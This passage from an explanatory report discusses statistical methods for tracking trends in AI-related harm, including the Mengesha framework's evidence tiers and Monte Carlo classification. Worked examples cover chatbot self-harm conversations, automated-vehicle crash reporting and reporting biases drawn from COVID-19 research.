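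Bounds can be enough for a decision. Manski recommends the *minimax-regret* rule, which means choosing the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose an inspection programme costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of damage if harm is rising but only $4 million if it is not. Running the programme when harm is not rising loses $6 million, while rejecting it when harm is rising forgoes $20 million, so under this rule the programme should run, and no estimate of the trend is needed.

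### Monitoring questions and evidence tiers

Mengesha and colleagues offer a simpler alternative to a full statistical model. Their framework compares two periods and places the change in a broad category, or in none if the evidence is too weak.

The analyst begins with a monitoring question that has four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a countable risk event and a timeframe. For chatbots and self-harm, the subject is conversations between US users and AI systems, and the opportunity arises when users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the system encourages or fails to discourage those thoughts or acts, and the timeframe is a calendar year. A question about teenagers who died would need different data, which might show a different trend.

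The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in both periods with the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash filings |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined into an estimate |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | Nothing adequate, so the analyst abstains |

Abstention applies when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. Otherwise, the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure determine the category:

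| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

In the "Mitigating" category, total harm can still grow if use grows fast enough.

The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor u and models the true value as log-normal, with a 95% range from the estimate divided by u to the estimate multiplied by u. An estimate of 4 million with a factor of 2 has a range of 2 million to 8 million. The analyst chooses u by judgement, since the framework has no formal model of the errors. An incident database can supply a minimum for harm, which removes any lower values from the distribution.

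A computer draws the four quantities many times and classifies each draw, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. Draws in which either trend is within about 5% of zero count as unclassifiable. The software then calculates a directional confidence for each trend:

c = | P(rise) − P(fall) |

This is 1 when the direction is certain and 0 when both directions are equally likely. The product of the two confidences is the total weight for the four categories, and the rest goes to "Unclassifiable".

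### The self-harm case

The AIID search described earlier found only two matching records for 2024. The search software reports no trend when either period has fewer than three full matches, so using the database alone leads to abstention. Using the database to set a minimum for harm also has no effect, because even the highest harm count from the 2025 records, 110,025, is far below the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations.

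The classification therefore depends on the Tier 2 estimates built from OpenAI's figures. In those estimates, harmful conversations rose by two thirds and all conversations of this kind tripled. Mengesha and colleagues use an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With these inputs, exposure rises in almost every draw. Harm per conversation falls by more than the 5% band in about 82% of draws and rises by more than that in about 14%, so the directional confidence is roughly 0.69. Dividing this 0.69 between Mitigating and Escalating in proportion to 82 and 14 gives about 59% and 10%. The published result is 58.6% Mitigating, 9.8% Escalating and 31.6% Unclassifiable.

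In the underlying model, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is about 84%. The adjustment deliberately lowers this to a weight of 58.6% to warn that the direction is uncertain, so readers could mistake these weights for the model's probabilities.

The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, even though the harm estimate is the number of conversations multiplied by the share that went badly. An error in the number of users affects both harm and exposure, so it should cancel out of harm per conversation. If this shared error were removed and the uncertainty factors stayed the same, the weights would be about 80% Mitigating, 5% Escalating and 15% Unclassifiable.

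Mengesha and colleagues apply OpenAI's measurements to every chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of web traffic fell from about 75% to 60% over the two years. A tipping-point analysis can again test how much this matters. If ChatGPT had 65% of these conversations in 2025, and every one on other platforms had gone badly, the overall share that went badly would have been 57%, slightly below the estimated 60% for 2024. The fall in harm per conversation therefore holds under almost any assumption about other platforms in 2025. It would not hold if OpenAI's own figures had a large error, or if the share of bad responses on other platforms was much lower in 2024.

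### When a stable bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals because stable biases cancel between periods. This follows from the basic relation, since p₁ / p₂ is 1 when reporting is constant, even if its level is uncertain. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimates that infections by April 18, 2020 were 3 to 20 times the number of confirmed cases. Confirmed cases would show the right growth if this multiplier stayed the same, but the estimated growth could be wrong by a factor of almost 7 if the multiplier could move from one end of the range to the other.

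In *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) simulated epidemics in a population of one million to test how changes in detection affect estimates of the reproductive number, the average number of people each infected person infects. When testing detected a constant 10% of cases, the estimates were unbiased apart from a short delay. When detection rose steadily, the estimates were too high. A sudden change in who could get a test distorted them by up to a factor of two, but only temporarily, because detected cases soon grew at the true rate again from a new level. A comparison of two years gives only one growth figure, so a jump in reporting between those years distorts the entire estimate.

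Pitzer and colleagues found that a change in reporting delays was the hardest problem to detect, because the share of positive tests barely changed. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* warns that falling detection can hide an epidemic's growth.

The framework's vehicle example shows how a stable bias can change. Mengesha and colleagues use federal reports of 537 automated-driving crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that miles driven grew from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and the result is 91% Mitigating. They treat the crash counts as Tier 1 evidence with an uncertainty factor of only 1.1. But the federal rules changed in June 2025 and exempted many minor crashes, so the reporting rate differs between the two years.

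Crashes per mile probably did fall. For them not to have fallen, reporting in 2025 would have to be 42% lower than in 2024. The new rules covered about 54% of the year, so to cause that drop they would have to exempt roughly three quarters of the crashes that companies previously reported. The size of the fall in crashes per mile is much less certain than a factor of 1.1 suggests.

### Formal models, simple categories and abstention

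A state-space model can use every month of data, while the two-period framework either misses a spike that has already reversed or treats it as steady change. The model can also correct for late records and give each audit the right weight. These advantages matter most when there are several years of data and at least two audits. Without audits, the extra equations mainly produce a smooth curve from the analyst's priors. A complicated method, such as that of Abraham and colleagues, can also lack a reporting rate altogether.

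The simple framework takes one to two hours per question, and readers can check each input. Of 44 AI risk professionals whom Mengesha and colleagues surveyed, 35 said they would have time to apply it, and 42 said they would use published results they could trust. But the uncertainty factors are personal judgements, so two analysts can reach different weights from the same sources. For a single pair of years without an anchor, the framework or a tipping point is probably the better choice.

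Abstention is a useful result in either approach. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms. Recorded breaches there fell from 117 to 50 between two yearly reports, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall may only reflect which organisations contributed data, so publishing it as a trend would have been misleading. No source counted attempted attacks, and abstaining made clear that this was the missing figure.

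Readers may mistake an abstention for good news. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, guards against this by treating the absence of a signal from an unmonitored source as unresolved, never as evidence of safety. An incident dashboard could do the same by showing "not enough evidence" instead of a zero or a flat line.

### What a published trend should show

Anyone who publishes a corrected trend should give readers enough information to undo the correction. For the AIID's growth from 2024 to 2025, with exposure held constant, that could look like this:

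| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Recorded series | 233 and 362 incidents |
| Assumed reporting paths | Reporting fell 20%: harm +94%. Constant: +55%. Rose 25%: +24%. Doubled: −22% |
| Prior sensitivity | Prior for log changes in reporting twice as wide as for harm: +9%. Equal: +25%. Half as wide: +42% |
| Date frozen | The date of the database snapshot behind each count |

The analyst should show the recorded series beside the corrected one because it is the only part others can verify. The reporting paths should include at least one that reverses the conclusion, if a plausible one exists. When the estimate depends on the prior as much as it does here, the analyst should report the whole range rather than a preferred figure.

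Readers can use the freeze date to check that late records had the same amount of time to arrive for each year. The software of Mengesha and colleagues allows three months after a period ends for late records to arrive. That is about half the mean delay for vehicle incidents, so a longer wait or a nowcast may be necessary.

The analyst should also explain how they counted any single failure that affected many people, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Sidhu and colleagues also describe a proposal to mark each incident's date as known, estimated or unknown. With those labels, an analyst could recalculate the yearly totals without the incidents whose dates are uncertain and see whether the trend changes.
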